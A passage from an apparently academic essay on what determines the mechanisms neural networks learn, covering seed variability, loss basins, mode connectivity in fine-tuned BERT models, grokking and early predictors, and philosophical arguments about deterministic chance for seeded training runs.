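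A phase diagram can also omit a variable that affects the outcome. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on addition modulo 97 with half of all pairs as training data, a setup that normally leads to grokking. They then changed only the data split, so that each pair (*a*, *b*) and its mirror image (*b*, *a*) were on the same side of it. Validation accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different seeds and splits. In an ordinary random split, about half of the validation pairs have their mirror image in the training data, while in the new split none do. A diagram that showed only the amount of training data would put both setups at the same point.

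### Settings where seeds disagree

None of these diagrams shows how often seeds disagree under one recipe. Measuring that requires repeating each setting with many seeds. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on the question-forming task with 50 seeds per setting, and varied how many of the copied statements had a clause in the middle of the main clause.

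Without any such statements, no seed led to the hierarchical rule. When nearly all the copied statements were of this kind, most seeds did. With mixed data, the seeds disagreed in two different ways. Some runs settled on one rule and scored either 0 or 100 per cent on the out-of-distribution test. In others, accuracy kept swinging up and down until the end of training. Qin and colleagues measured this by total variation, the average change in accuracy from one checkpoint to the next:

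TV = (1 ÷ |*T*|) × Σ_{*t* in *T*} |Acc_*t* − Acc_{*t*−1}|

where *T* is the set of checkpoints, saved every 2,000 steps. A run that stays at 50 per cent has a total variation of 0, while one that alternates between 20 and 80 per cent has a total variation of 0.6.

The variety of the copied statements also mattered. With fewer than five different sentence structures among 50,000 statements, training was stable but the networks learned no general rule. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and failed on new ones. With about 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule.

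The picture of two valleys fits the runs that settled but not the ones that kept swinging, whose final score depends on when training stops. Something similar would happen in the one-weight network if random pushes were strong enough to keep carrying the weight back and forth over the ridge. We could soon predict very little from the side where it started. This is only an analogy, because the team measured accuracy, not the shape of the loss. The scores were clearly bimodal only after the team excluded the unstable runs, so an outcome distribution for these recipes should report them separately.

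### Barriers between fine-tuned BERT models

Nobody can map the basins of a network with millions of weights point by point. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, instead measured the loss along straight lines between finished networks. They used the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, which did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs but not on HANS. If *θ*_A and *θ*_B are the weights of two networks, the points on the line between them are

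*θ*_*α* = *αθ*_A + (1 − *α*)*θ*_B, with *α* from 0 to 1

The team moved along each line between two networks in steps of 0.1 and computed the loss of each blended network on 512 ordinary examples. Researchers call two networks linearly mode connected when the loss does not rise along the line between them. A mode is a low-loss solution that training finds.

The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its two ends:

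BH(*θ*_A, *θ*_B) = max_*α* [*L*(*θ*_*α*) − (*αL*(*θ*_A) + (1 − *α*)*L*(*θ*_B))]

The barrier height can miss a bump in the middle of a line. If the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, the barrier height is 0, because no point is higher than the ends. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap as the largest barrier height on any segment of the line. Here the gap is 0.2, on the segment between the second and fourth points.

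They sorted the 100 networks into two clusters of 88 and 12, using the convexity gap as the distance between networks. The barriers on lines joining two networks were small within a cluster and large between clusters. They did the same for networks trained to decide whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The table gives the average scores in each cluster, using accuracy for MNLI and HANS and two other standard scores, F1 and MCC, for the rest.

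| Training task | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | ordinary examples | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap misleading | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | ordinary examples (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS, reordered words (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | ordinary examples (MCC) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | sentences from other sources (MCC) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

The MNLI clusters correspond to two strategies. Networks in the smaller cluster behave as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster are sensitive to syntax, which leads them to a different shortcut. They treat a premise as entailing any complete phrase or clause within it. For example, they would label "If the doctor called, the lawyer left" as entailing "The doctor called." The smaller cluster does better on such sentences.

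The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. The QQP clusters differ more clearly on ordinary examples than on PAWS, and Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be the right description of the difference. The smaller CoLA cluster contains only one of the 48 networks.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst MNLI networks on the lexical overlap tests and joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Networks joined within a group worked almost as well as the originals. Networks joined across groups also worked well if the join came early, but their accuracy on ordinary examples dropped significantly if it came after about three-quarters of the layers. The two groups therefore seem to share their early processing and differ in the last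 few layers.

The checkpoint test that Saphra describes in her essay, which suggests that runs can become trapped in a cluster, comes from this study. It used the QQP networks rather than the MNLI networks with the clearest difference in strategy. The networks that drifted towards the larger cluster had been near the edge of the smaller one. Runs may also stay in a cluster simply because training programs often reduce the learning rate towards zero at the end.

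The clusters also depend on the training procedure. They largely disappeared when training started with the classifier layer alone and then moved to the whole network. The loss for that layer alone has a single valley, so every run begins the second stage from about the same weights. This resembles narrowing the spread of starting weights in the one-weight example. RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining, also showed no clear clusters, though the barriers between its runs were about as high as those between BERT runs.

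### Why a low-loss region may not be a basin of attraction

Tian and colleagues define a low-loss region as the set of all weights whose loss is below a threshold *L*_th:

*S* = {*θ* : *L*(*θ*) ≤ *L*_th}

A basin of attraction also depends on the optimizer, which this definition leaves out. In the one-weight network with *h* = 0.2 and a starting weight of −2, small steps lead to the lower solution at −0.879. With the same loss function but a learning rate of 0.5, the first step is 0.5 × (−2 + 8 + 0.2) = 3.1. This takes the weight over the ridge to 1.1, and the run ends at the upper solution, so −2 is now in that solution's basin.

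The barrier height can also be positive when there is no ridge. With *h* = 0.5 there is only one valley, and the loss falls steadily from *w* = −1 to *w* = 1. The loss is 0 at the midpoint and the average of its values at the two ends is −0.25, so the barrier height is 0.25. Someone who stopped one run at −1 and another at 1 would find a barrier between them, although more training would take both to the same solution. This is why it matters whether Juneja and colleagues' clusters persist during training.

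Even a real ridge may not separate two networks completely, because a space with millions of dimensions may contain a path around it. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant loss between their two MNLI clusters. Networks along these paths relied more on lexical overlap, so behaviour differed even though loss barely changed. Tian and colleagues connected pairs of independently trained addition networks by paths on which the loss stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85 per cent. They succeeded in all ten repetitions and conjecture that the whole low-loss region is connected. If so, all these networks lie in the same region, and being in it can't explain why any two of them differ.

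In Tian and colleagues' account of grokking, a run first enters the region where training loss is low, then keeps moving through it until it reaches a part where validation loss is also low. This region attracts the run, but it contains both networks that generalize and networks that don't.

Training also uses random batches, so the same starting weights can lead to different solutions under different data orders. One can count the data order as part of the starting state, and then each state has one outcome again. Or one can give each set of starting weights a probability *q*_R(*m* | *w*₀), the share of data orders that lead from *w*₀ to mechanism type *m*. The outcome distribution is then

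*P*_R(*m*) = ∫ *q*_R(*m* | *w*₀) *ρ*_R(*w*₀) d*w*₀

If the data order makes no difference, *q* is always 0 or 1 and this reduces to the earlier formula. The CoLA networks show that the data order can matter. They apparently all started from identical weights, including those of the classifier, and differed only in data order, yet one of the 48 ended up in a cluster of its own, which no boundary between starting weights could explain.

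### What a basin explains

Some explanations in biology work by showing that the starting state does not matter. The best-known example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population of 100 males and 200 females has 600 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so males average six offspring and females three. Parents who tend to produce sons will then have more grandchildren, and males become more common until the advantage disappears. A shortage of females corrects itself in the same way.

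Sober (1983), in *Equilibrium explanation*, argued that this explains the ratio without describing any population's actual history, because it shows that many different histories would have led to the same result. He contrasted this kind of explanation with causal explanation, which describes how the result actually came about. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, similarly holds that many optimality models in biology explain through an equilibrium without accurately representing the actual causes.

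When *h* is above 0.385, the one-weight network has an explanation of this kind. A run ends at the upper solution because every run does, and its starting weight affects only how long the run takes to get there.

Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation for their small addition network. Suppose the network gets every training example right and its decoder never gives the same answer for two different sums of embeddings. If the training data include 6 + 8 and 5 + 9, which both make 14, then *E*₆ + *E*₈ must equal *E*₅ + *E*₉. Each pair of examples with the same answer gives an equation like this, and with enough equations the embeddings must be evenly spaced on a line. The network can then add pairs it has never seen.

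To work out how training reaches this arrangement, the team replaced the real loss with a simpler one that measures how far the embeddings are from satisfying the equations. The embeddings at time *t* are then

*E*(*t*) = Σ_*i* *a*_*i* *v*_*i* e^(−*λ*_*i* *t*)

The training data determine the patterns *v*_*i* and the rates *λ*_*i* at which they fade, while the starting embeddings determine only the coefficients *a*_*i*. If exactly two of the rates are zero, everything fades except the evenly spaced line. The seed affects the line's position and the spacing of the numbers, but almost every seed leads to a line. With too little data, more of the rates are zero, and irregularities in the starting embeddings never disappear.

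For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that random training sets begin to force networks to form the line once they contain about 40 per cent of all pairs. Liu and colleagues found that the number of steps networks needed to form the line in real training changed at the same point. The theory predicted training times only roughly, perhaps because it leaves out the decoder. Still, it explains why seeds agree above a certain amount of data, which 50 matching runs alone would not explain.

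When there are two basins, no explanation covers all starting states. The lower basin is by definition the set of starting states that lead to the lower solution. Saying that a run with *h* = 0.2 reached the lower solution because it began in the lower basin therefore seems as empty as the explanation given by the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

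The charge is fair if we can only find out which basin a run began in by seeing where it ended. In the one-weight network, though, we can find the boundary without training anything, by solving *w* − *w*³ + 0.2 = 0. The statement "it started at −0.5, which is below −0.209" could have been false, and we can check its consequences. A run that started at −1.5 would have ended in the same place and one that started at −0.1 would not, so the only thing that mattered about the starting weight was which side of the boundary it was on. If *h* had been 0.4, the run from −0.5 would have reached the upper solution.

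Some defenders of causal explanation would add that the explanation has two levels. The starting weight is the reason the run ended where it did, and the shape of the loss is the reason that starting weight had that effect. On this view, a basin map explains why one part of a run's causal history mattered, so it does not compete with that history. For the distribution question, *h* and the spread of the starting weights explain why the share is 58 per cent, which is the kind of fact that Woodward says probabilistic theories can explain.

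The BERT clusters only partly meet the demand for independent measurement. Juneja and colleagues identified them from the loss alone, and the loss on the training examples also predicted performance on HANS. Results on HANS could therefore have refuted the claim that a network ignores word order because it is in the smaller cluster. But the clusters consist of trained networks. To explain why a run entered one of them, researchers would need to measure something in its starting weights, its data order or its first training steps.

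## Whether initial weights and early training predict the mechanism

An early feature could predict which basin a run will enter without explaining the outcome, because the feature may not help produce the mechanism.

### Fixed, predictable and explained

A network's starting conditions determine its mechanism type if training from them always produces the same type. This is trivially true when the training recipe is fully specified and the starting conditions include the order of every later batch. Whether the initial weights alone determine the type is an empirical question, because it depends on whether changing the data order can change the type.

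An outcome is predictable from the start if someone can make a forecast that works for new seeds, beats guessing from the outcome distribution, and takes less compute than training the network. Without the limit on compute, every outcome fixed at the start would be predictable, since one could train the network and look.

A feature of the start explains the outcome if changing that feature, and as little else as possible, would have changed the mechanism type.

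In the one-weight network with *h* = 0.2, all three hold. The starting weight fixes where the run ends, comparing it with −0.209 predicts this with almost no computation, and the side of the boundary explains it. But an outcome can be fixed without being easy to predict. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a string of digits, so the text fixes whether the last digit is odd, but nobody knows how to find out without computing the whole string. Training could likewise have an outcome that is fixed at the start but that nobody knows how to predict without running it.

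A feature may also predict the mechanism without explaining it. Suppose that opposite signs in two groups of starting weights cause mechanism B (subtraction) in the number-comparison network and also raise the loss before the first step. A high starting loss would then predict B, but raising the loss in some other way would not produce B. A feature that does explain an outcome may still predict it badly. Untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis, but most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who predicted it for all of them would usually be wrong.

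### Copying a run partway through

A branching experiment measures how much of the outcome is still open at a given point in training. A researcher trains a network to step *t* and saves a checkpoint, including any running averages that the optimizer keeps. She makes many copies, continues each with a fresh data order, and sorts the finished networks by mechanism type. If *q*_t(*m*) is the share of copies that end with type *m*, the remaining uncertainty in bits is

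*H*_t = −Σ_*m* *q*_t(*m*) log₂ *q*_t(*m*)

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The following numbers are invented for one run of the number-comparison recipe.

| What the researcher knows | Share ending with A | Share ending with B | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the recipe | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| The starting weights (step 0) | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| The checkpoint at step 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 0.47 |
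| The checkpoint at step 5,000 | 1% | 99% | 0.08 |

Learning the starting weights makes her less certain here, because they raise the probability of B from 30 to 50 per cent. This can happen in a single run, but the uncertainty averaged over many runs cannot increase with *t*, since a later checkpoint carries at least as much information about the outcome as an earlier one. If the average at step 0 is still 0.88 bits, the starting weights alone give no information about the mechanism. If it is 0, they determine the mechanism and the data order makes no difference.

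She needs many copies to measure a small remaining chance of another outcome. At step 5,000, each copy has a 99 per cent chance of ending with B. If she ran only 20 copies, all of them would end with B about 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰), and she would wrongly conclude that the outcome was already certain.

The experiment shows when the outcome is settled but doesn't identify the cause. She can still use the timing to narrow her search. In this run, a feature that first appears at step 6,000 appears too late to have had much effect on the outcome.

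### Early instability in image classifiers

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the method, which they called instability analysis, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They trained an image classifier for *k* steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They then measured the barrier on the straight line between the two networks' weights, using error rather than loss, and did not sort the results by mechanism. They called the network stable at step *k* if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. For each network they averaged nine comparisons, from three sets of starting weights.

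| Network | Training pictures | Share of training completed when it became stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point the team tested. At step 0, blends of every network except LeNet did no better than random guessing.

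Copies made later in training might look stable only because they have less time to drift apart. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run, with the learning rate reset to its initial schedule. The results did not change, so in these two networks, neither the shorter training time nor a learning rate falling towards zero is enough to explain why the copies stay together.

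Networks can diverge even when they see the data in the same order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with identical data order and other training noise, but slightly changed the weights of one. Changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 at the start of training produced a large barrier between the finished networks. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only a change of about 10 per cent of the initial weight scale still produced a barrier.

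The barrier probably reflects more than a different ordering of the same neurons in the two networks. Reordering the neurons to match the networks as closely as possible did not shrink the barriers. A better matching method might, but internal activity also differed between the copies.

The start of training was less sensitive when the network was wider and shallower or the learning rate rose more slowly at first, but even both changes together did not remove the barriers. Pretrained networks are usually far more stable than randomly initialized ones, though more pretraining does not always help. On two of Kwok and colleagues' language fine-tuning tasks, BERT models pretrained for 2 million steps had larger barriers than those pretrained for 20,000 or 200,000. This makes it less surprising that fine-tuned BERT runs can end up trapped in different clusters.

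### Sensitive weights and robust mechanisms

If two networks' initial weights differ in only one value, almost any summary of those weights will be the same for both. So if the networks end in different regions of the loss surface, no rough summary of the initial weights can predict which region each will reach. But neither study sorted networks by mechanism. Networks in different regions can still use the same mechanism, so the mechanism may be predictable even if the region isn't.

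In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained networks on modular addition, giving each neuron a position in space and penalizing long connections, which leaves a network sparse enough to draw as a diagram. The network in their main example, with modulus 59, looked like a tree with three modules whose outputs combined like votes. Removing any one module reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ to the starting weights and trained again. From the second layer to the output, the new network was "quite different" from the original, although most of the modules were in the same places.

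They conjecture that training has many branching points, where a tiny change leads to another basin. The noise changed the mechanism if individual connections are compared, but apparently not if the only criterion is whether several modules vote. Networks from different seeds also had similar trees, usually with an odd number of modules. The comparison is based on a few diagrams judged by eye. Ordinary training may be less sensitive to tiny changes, because this training method also swaps neurons at regular intervals to shorten connections, and a tiny difference could change which swap the program makes.

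### Which frequencies survive

Between individual connections and the general plan lies the choice of frequencies. A trained network keeps only a few of them, although its random starting embeddings contain a little of every frequency. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, asked whether the starting embeddings determine which ones survive. For frequency *k* and modulus *p*, they combined the embeddings *E*_*n* of all the numbers into

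*F*_*k* = Σ_*n* e^(−2π*ikn*/*p*) *E*_*n*

and called the squared length of *F*_*k* the signal of that frequency. It is large if the embeddings already lie roughly on a circle with frequency *k*.

They used ten sets of starting embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other starting weights and the data. This is a branching experiment from step 0 that holds only part of the start constant. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85. But each survival rate is an average over 50 runs, which removes most of the variation between them. If a frequency survives in 25 of the 50, knowing that rate exactly still leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether it will survive in the next run.

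The team also tried to predict whether each frequency would survive, using its signal and the signal's rate of change in the first few steps, and got 83.8 per cent right. Only three to five of the 29 frequencies for modulus 59 usually survive, so always guessing "does not survive" would be right 83 to 90 per cent of the time, unless the test contained similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

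Changing the initial signal gives better evidence. Ding and colleagues enlarged or shrank one frequency in the starting embeddings, left the others alone, and trained the network. The frequency survived nearly every time when its signal was far above the rest, and rarely when it was far below. The initial signal is therefore a cause of survival as well as a predictor, but it isn't the only cause. When Ding and colleagues built embeddings with two strong frequencies and almost nothing of the others, the strongest always survived, but sometimes a frequency with almost no initial signal returned and survived too.

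Later theory explains how such a contest can work inside a single neuron. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network in which each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies and ends up with input and output weights that are waves of the same frequency. Training also aligns the two waves, so that if the input wave is shifted by an angle *φ*, the output wave is shifted by *ψ* = 2*φ*. For a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs, they prove that a frequency that starts out largest and closest to this alignment grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate the neuron. Each frequency's initial size and alignment can be calculated from the starting weights.

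So the initial weights can predict a great deal about single neurons. But He and colleagues used 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, which has only 11 frequencies, and the trained network contained all of them. If each neuron's frequency were drawn at random from the 11, the probability that 512 neurons would miss even one would be below 10⁻²⁰. The seed determines which neuron carries which frequency in this network, but practically every seed gives the same set of frequencies because there are so many neurons. Ding's networks kept only a few of many frequencies, so there the initial weights could affect the set as well.

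### The scale of the starting weights

The initialization settings in a training recipe can also matter. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on sequences that contain a number followed by two instructions. Instruction 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2, and 4 subtracts 8. The training data followed these rules for 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of instructions. For "3 then 4", which should subtract 10, the training answers subtracted only 6. The pair "4 then 3" never appeared in the training data.

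A network that has learned the four separate instructions will subtract 10 for "4 then 3". One that treats the order of a pair as irrelevant will subtract 6. The team drew the starting weights of each layer from a normal distribution with standard deviation

*σ* = 1 ÷ *d*^*γ*

where *d* is the number of inputs to the layer. Small starting weights (a high *γ*) favoured the separate instructions, which the team calls reasoning. Larger ones favoured the symmetric answer, which it classes as memorizing. With very large starting weights, deep networks failed even on pairs they had seen. The team found the same trend in GPT-2, an older language model design, with four runs per setting.

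Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network with small weights has to build up its capacity gradually, so it first finds the solution that requires the least learning. That solution involves learning four instructions, whereas learning each unordered pair separately involves ten mappings. Their analysis of the attention layers supports the distinction. In the symmetric networks, the first layer merged the two instructions before combining them with the number.

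But scale can hardly explain why two seeds of one recipe differ. In a layer with 100 inputs, raising *γ* from 0.5 to 1 reduces the standard deviation of the initial weights from 0.1 to 0.01, whereas the measured standard deviation of 10,000 random weights typically varies by only 0.7 per cent between seeds. The scale experiment helps answer the distribution question by showing how a recipe favours one solution. It doesn't measure how often seeds disagree at a given scale, because the team tried nine learning rates for each of three seeds, kept the best score for each type of answer, and averaged these scores across seeds.

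### Signs that appear during training

Some predictors can be measured only after training begins. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* measures oscillations in the training loss during the first 400 steps and compares them with validation accuracy at step 10,000. The oscillations and the accuracy showed a similar pattern across a grid of learning rates and weight decays. If this holds up, a researcher could abandon unpromising settings after 4 per cent of the usual training time.

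This again compares training recipes rather than seeds. It also doesn't show that oscillations cause generalization, because the learning rate and weight decay can affect both. High learning rates tended to increase the oscillations without leading to generalization, which is evidence against a simple causal link.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) describe an early sign closer to the mechanism. They trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31, each with new starting weights and a new data split, using an unusual optimizer whose steps do not shrink as the gradient does. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, all the networks got every training example right and their training loss varied by less than 8 per cent, while accuracy on held-out examples rose from zero to over 90 per cent.

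At intervals, the researchers fitted a separate output layer to each network's internal features, using only the training examples. They never installed this layer in the network, so it could not affect the run. It reached 90 per cent on held-out examples more than 3,000 updates before the network did, which shows that the features needed for the solution were present before the network's own output layer used them well. The test therefore detects part of the mechanism early and predicts when a network will generalize. The experiment could not show whether it also predicts which networks will generalize, because all 20 did.

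Such signs may not exist for every task. Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained networks to tell ordered from disordered patterns in a physics model of a magnet. Their measures showed the modular addition network developing before it generalized, but showed no sign of this in the magnet task. They leave open the possibility that a better measure might reveal one.

### Attention patterns in ten Pythia runs per size

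The largest models with direct evidence on this question are from the Pythia family. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The team counted a model as having the ability if its most probable next token was correct at the final checkpoint, and searched 154 checkpoints to find when this began.

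Some seeds of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten seeds did at both 160 million and 410 million weights. The point in training when models learned it also varied widely between seeds, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint with the ability and inserted them, one attention head at a time, into the checkpoint just before it. They then selected the heads with the largest effect, up to 16. Inserting these heads' patterns together recovered most of the jump. One head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to copy, and the task needed both. They found similar results for three other tasks.

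This is a constitutive finding. It shows that the earlier network lacked the attention patterns but the rest of it could already use them. It doesn't explain why training produced the patterns with one seed and not another, because the team inserted them into a saved model without changing its training.

In a second set of experiments, they did intervene on training, using small transformers and artificial tasks with known correct patterns. In one task, each output depends on whether the sum of three of 16 input bits is odd or even. Normally the loss stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly, and different seeds learn the outputs in different orders. When the team pushed the attention scores towards the correct pattern, the networks learned smoothly and almost at once. In another task, with 512 cells, networks given this help learned immediately, while none made progress in 10,000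 steps without it. Finding the pattern is therefore a cause of success in these tasks. It is reasonable to guess that the same holds for pretraining a language model, but the Pythia experiments don't test this.

The team also found that more attention heads helped, and suggested that each head has an independent chance of finding a useful pattern. If that chance were 10 per cent, at least one of eight heads would find the pattern in 57 per cent of runs (1 − 0.9⁸), and at least one of 16 heads would in 81 per cent. This could explain why larger models succeed more often, but not which seeds succeed. All the Pythia models were small and the tasks were simple, so more complex abilities in large models may depend on other things.

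### Telling a cause from an early sign

To test whether an early feature causes the mechanism, a researcher has to change the feature, keep the rest of the starting state and the data order the same, and finish training. If the mechanism changes as predicted, the feature is a cause. If the same mechanism forms anyway, the feature was only a sign of some other cause or of a process already under way.

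Suppose again that 60 per cent of the seeds with opposite signs in two groups of starting weights lead to B, and that other seeds never do. The researcher takes 100 seeds without opposite signs and flips the signs of one group of weights. If the opposite signs cause B, about 60 of the 100 networks should now have B. If some third feature produces both the signs and B, nearly all of the networks should still have A.

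The sensitivity of early training makes this test harder to interpret. If changing one weight can change a run's outcome, altering a feature may change the outcome merely because it disturbs the weights. The researcher therefore needs a control group with random weight changes of the same size that leave the feature unchanged. It also helps to change the feature in both directions. Ding's team found that a frequency survived more often when its signal was strengthened and less often when it was weakened, a pattern that an arbitrary disturbance would not produce.

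A partly formed mechanism is harder to use as an explanation. If she erases a faint subtraction circuit at step 2,000 and the network ends up with A instead of B, the circuit was a cause of the final mechanism, but citing it comes close to saying that the network has B because it was developing B. She can look for a fuller explanation by branching from step 1,000, before any trace of the circuit. If 99 per cent of the copies end with B, something earlier had already determined the outcome, and the circuit was mainly a sign of it. If the copies split evenly between A and B, the explanation lies in what happened between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and she can compare the batches that different copies received.

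## Chance when the seed fixes the outcome

An ordinary run of a fully specified recipe has a fixed outcome, unlike a branching experiment, which leaves part of the outcome open. Recipe *R* with seed 17 produces mechanism B every time, yet it seems natural to say that the recipe had a 30 per cent chance of producing B. That would be a deterministic chance, an objective probability strictly between 0 and 1 for an outcome that prior conditions fix. Philosophers disagree about whether such chances exist.

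They can agree on the value of *P*_R(B). If a program accepts any 32-bit seed, there are 4,294,967,296 possible seeds, and if about 1.29 billion of them lead to B, then *P*_R(B) is 0.3. They disagree about whether this proportion of seeds is also the chance that a particular run had of ending with B.

### Schaffer's case against deterministic chance

Schaffer (2007), in *Deterministic Chance?*, argues that in a deterministic world only a function whose values are all 0 or 1 can play the role of chance. That role consists of chance's connections to things such as rational belief, possibility and laws of nature. Glynn (2010), in *Deterministic Chance*, rejects this conclusion but sets out the three main arguments for it step by step, and each applies to seed 17.

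The argument from belief uses David Lewis's Principal Principle. Let *C* be a reasonable person's initial degrees of belief (credences), *X* the proposition that the chance of *p* is *x*, and *E* any other admissible evidence. Then

*C*(*p* | *X* and *E*) = *x*

Evidence is admissible if it affects belief in *p* only through beliefs about the chance of *p*. Lewis held that the history of the world so far and the laws of nature are generally admissible. Just before the run starts, that history includes the code, the data, the machine and the seed, 17, in the configuration file. Together with the laws, these facts entail B, so a reasonable person who knew them all would be certain of B. The chance of B must then be 1, not 0.3. In most examples this person is imaginary, since nobody knows where every molecule of a tossed coin is, but anyone with the same machine can run the seeded training in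 advance and learn whether B is true.

According to the argument from possibility, an outcome has a chance above zero at a given time only if it occurs in some possible world with the same laws and the same history up to that time. So the network from seed 17 could have had a 70 per cent chance of ending with A only if the same recipe, seed and machine led to A in some such world. Determinism rules out such a world if the network actually ended without A.

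The third argument is that the laws and the history together must entail what the chance is. The laws that govern the computer entail that the run ends with B, so they give B a chance of 1, not 0.3.

Gallow defends deterministic chance in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, but still finds some deterministic outcomes very hard to see as matters of chance. His example is a machine that tosses a coin so precisely that it lands on whichever side faced up at the start, even though an ordinary toss might have exactly the same initial conditions. A seeded training run is more like this machine's toss than an ordinary one, because we can repeat it at will.

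### Chances at the level of the recipe

Glynn replies that one event can have several chances at the same time, one for each level of description. He imagines crossing two pea plants that each carry gene versions for both round and wrinkled peas and for both yellow and green ones. Mendel's laws give the offspring a 0.1875 chance of having round, green peas. In a deterministic world, the laws of particle physics give that same outcome a chance of 1 or 0. The two values are compatible if chance depends on a level as well as on the event, the world and the time. The network from seed 17 could likewise have had a 0.3 chance of B at the level of the recipe and a chance of 1 at the level of the computer's individual operations.

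Glynn then restates Schaffer's principles so that each concerns only one level. Lower-level laws are inadmissible evidence about a higher-level chance, because they carry further information about the outcome. An outcome is possible if the laws of its own level do not rule it out.

He supports this change with an argument that applies well to computers. Suppose that physics is not quite deterministic, and that a cosmic ray has a tiny probability of flipping a bit during the run and leading to A. A is now possible, so Schaffer's principle no longer forbids a 70 per cent chance of A. If we shield the machine perfectly, the chance drops to zero under the principle, even though the 70 per cent never had anything to do with cosmic rays.

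Seeds also raise a problem for Glynn that pea plants do not. "The same seed gives the same result" is a regularity that every programmer knows, not a law of particle physics, and it seems to belong to the same level as facts about recipes. Once someone has run seed 17 and got B, that result is part of history, and together with the regularity it entails that the next run with seed 17 will also end with B. Glynn could assign the regularity to a lower level, but he would need a reason other than keeping the chance at 0.3.

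He also grants that someone who knew all the laws and the whole history should plausibly go by the lowest-level chance. Lyon (2010), in *Deterministic probability*, thinks this disqualifies the higher-level values as chances. Lewis had pointed out that uncertainty based on a known chance is resilient, meaning that no further evidence about the past removes it. Uncertainty based on the 30 per cent figure is not resilient, because looking up the seed in a table of earlier results removes it.

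In *Emergent Chance*, List and Pivato (2015) agree with Glynn that chance is relative to a level, but they think that his account and similar ones do not rule out that higher-level chances are merely the beliefs of someone with limited information. They therefore remove the lower-level details from the description altogether by grouping fine-grained states into coarser ones. They define a history as a path through the states, and call it indeterministic if some early part of it has more than one possible continuation. Coarse histories can branch even when no fine-grained history does.

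Their example is a number *s* between 0 and 1 that changes at each step by the rule

*f*(*s*) = 2*s* if *s* ≤ ½, and 2 − 2*s* if *s* > ½

Starting from 1/7, the number becomes 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7, 4/7 and so on. If we record only whether each number is in the lower or upper half of the range, the history is low, low, high, high, low, high. Every sequence of lows and highs comes from some starting number, and the starting numbers that produce a given sequence of length *t* fill an interval of length 1/2^*t*. The coarse history therefore behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, even though the rule and the starting number determine every step.

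List and Pivato also give a test for whether a probability is purely epistemic, meaning that it reflects only ignorance. It is if it becomes 0 or 1 once we take into account the complete history so far, described at the same level. Suppose we describe training runs by their recipe and final mechanism and leave out the seed. Before a run ends, its complete history at this level is that someone started recipe *R*, which can continue with A or with B. By this test, the 0.3 is therefore not purely epistemic. If the run has finished but the researcher hasn't looked at the network yet, her 0.3 is purely epistemic, because the history already contains the result.

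This makes chances easy to obtain. In physics, a coarse description leaves out details that nobody could measure or handle. The seed is a short number in a text file, and including it in the description removes the chance. List and Pivato accept that the level may be chosen for purely practical reasons, and hold that chances relative to that level are still objective. But they also acknowledge that their coarse histories are compatible with chances other than one half, and that symmetry only makes one half the most natural choice. A and B have no such symmetry. To get 0.3 rather than some other number, we have to count seeds, which the coarse description leaves out.

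### What a recipe can do and what a run can do

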